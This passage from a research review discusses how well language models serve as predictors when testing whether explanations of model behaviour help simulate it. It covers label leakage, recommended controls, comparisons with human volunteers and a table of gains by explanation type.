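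With three of the four predictors, adding explanations produced only small gains, whether the explanations were lists of concepts, highlighted words or written reasons. The fourth predictor, Llama-3.1-8B, did not show the same pattern. On film reviews, predictors gave the correct answer almost every time regardless of what they had been shown, even though the classifier was wrong on half of the reviews.

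The content of the explanations also seemed to matter surprisingly little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated the class "dentist" with dentistry and teeth, while another listed scholarship and professors as evidence against it. The average score was 71.2% with both methods.

Poché and colleagues note that this does not prove predictors ignore explanations. The explanations may have contained little new information for a predictor. The clearest gains came on emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the predictor could not rely on solving the task itself. But when the researchers explicitly told predictors to reproduce the classifier's output even if their own answer differed, scores generally fell.

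An earlier solution was to hide the class names, so that the predictor has to answer "Class_0" instead of "surgeon" and work out what each class means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues show that this rewards explanations for giving away the names. They invented an explanation that contains only the name of the predicted class. It links Class_0 to the concept "surgeon" but reveals nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons. With the names hidden, it beat every real method. Removing the word "surgeon" from explanations would not fully solve the problem, since "performs operations" would reveal the class just as well.

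The two problems bias the results in different directions. A language model that solves the task directly is more accurate both with and without explanations, which leaves less room for improvement and can make a useful explanation look useless. An explanation that leaks the class names raises accuracy only when the model sees it, so it can look useful when it is not.

Poché and colleagues recommend several controls:

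- Include many cases in which the model is wrong.
- Test an explanation that only leaks the labels, and distrust any ranking in which it wins.
- Use several predictors, preferably strong ones, and report their results separately.
- Repeat the test often enough for stable estimates, and report the size of the effects as well as their significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that a predictor cannot solve from general knowledge.

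Their own predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations. CHIVE already follows some of this advice, since a predictor can't work out just from knowing how the function works whether renaming the function's parameters will stop Gemma's error. Like the leaked labels, the explanations borrowed from other families in Mayne and colleagues' study show how much a predictor gains from text that isn't about the model in question.

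### Do predictors resemble people?

A language model is a good substitute for a person only if it succeeds and fails on roughly the same questions. It is not enough that both can take the shortcut of solving the task themselves.

Hong and Roth compared the two directly in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, where their volunteers' accuracy had risen by only two points. A language model matched the volunteers' yes-or-no predictions on 60.1% of questions before seeing explanations and 59.1% after. This is not far above the agreement of about 52% that would be expected if people and the model were each right on 61% of questions and their errors were unrelated. Judging whether the model was a worse substitute than another person would also require knowing how often two people agreed.

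Explanations improved the language models' scores far more than the volunteers'. Averaged over all explanations and question types, the gain was about 31 percentage points for the weaker of two predictors and 15 for the stronger. Hong and Roth attribute the difference to the weaker predictor having more room to improve. On questions with added context, for example, it started at 40.5% and the stronger one at 62.7%. Measuring each gain as a share of the room for improvement would narrow the difference. For example, a 30-point gain from 40% closes half of the gap to 100%, and a 15-point gain from 60% closes 37.5% of it.

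The volunteers also had plenty of room for improvement, so a lack of room doesn't explain their smaller gain. Part of the reason may be that the language models could decline to guess, whereas the volunteers had to answer. A score of 40.5% on yes-or-no questions is below chance, which suggests that declining counted as a failure. An explanation could then raise a model's score by making it guess more often, even if its guesses were no better.

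How much an explanation appears to help can depend on which model is used as the predictor, and it is not obvious which model is closest to a human reader. A weak model might miss implications that most people would see, while a strong one might predict correctly without the explanation even when a person would need it.

### Which explanations help a predictor most

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compares several kinds of explanation for the answers that three small language models gave to questions about Wikipedia passages. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions, GPT-5-mini received a model's answer to one question and predicted the same model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions, averaged over the three models.

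| Explanation | Gain, percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning written before the answer | 21.5 |
| The most influential sentence of the passage | 13.8 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8.6 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.5 |
| Influential text, rewritten by a language model | 2.1 |
| The most influential words alone | −0.3 |

Reasoning written before the answer did about six times as well as a justification written after it. In Hong and Roth's earlier study, the justifications did slightly better. A ranking of explanation types from one dataset may therefore not hold on another.

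The reasoning also seems to have helped partly by supplying facts about the passage. In one example, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the predictor first guessed 1890. After reading in the model's reasoning that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, the predictor correctly changed its guess to "no answer". A predictor could use that fact to answer the question, whichever model it was trying to predict. Hong and Roth tested this by giving the predictor one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another model. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models by 18.2 points on average, so most of the benefit carried over, as in Mayne and colleagues' comparison.

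The explanations that most help a predictor may not be the ones people prefer. Rewriting made the explanations more fluent, which might well appeal to human readers, but the rewritten versions helped the predictor much less than a quoted sentence in a fixed template did. Hong and Roth say it is an open question how closely a language model's success at simulation matches the way people process explanations.

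### What a predictor cannot stand in for

A language model could match people's predictions perfectly and still provide no evidence about screening. According to the screening conjecture, people lose interest after a first glance. The predictor in these tests can't do that, because it receives the whole explanation with an instruction to make a prediction. Its running time depends on the length of the text and the hardware, and it isn't asked whether the explanation is acceptable. Most people might dismiss an explanation with a high NSG, or accept the explanation of GPT-5.2's principle, which misled all five predictors.

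Researchers could ask a language model for acceptance ratings instead of predictions. In the study by Domnich and colleagues, Llama 3 70B came close to people's average ratings of counterfactual explanations, but only after training on ratings that people had given. A model trained this way might reproduce people's ratings of new explanations, but it would not show whether people had checked simulatability before thinking about causes, because the ratings it learned from do not contain that information.
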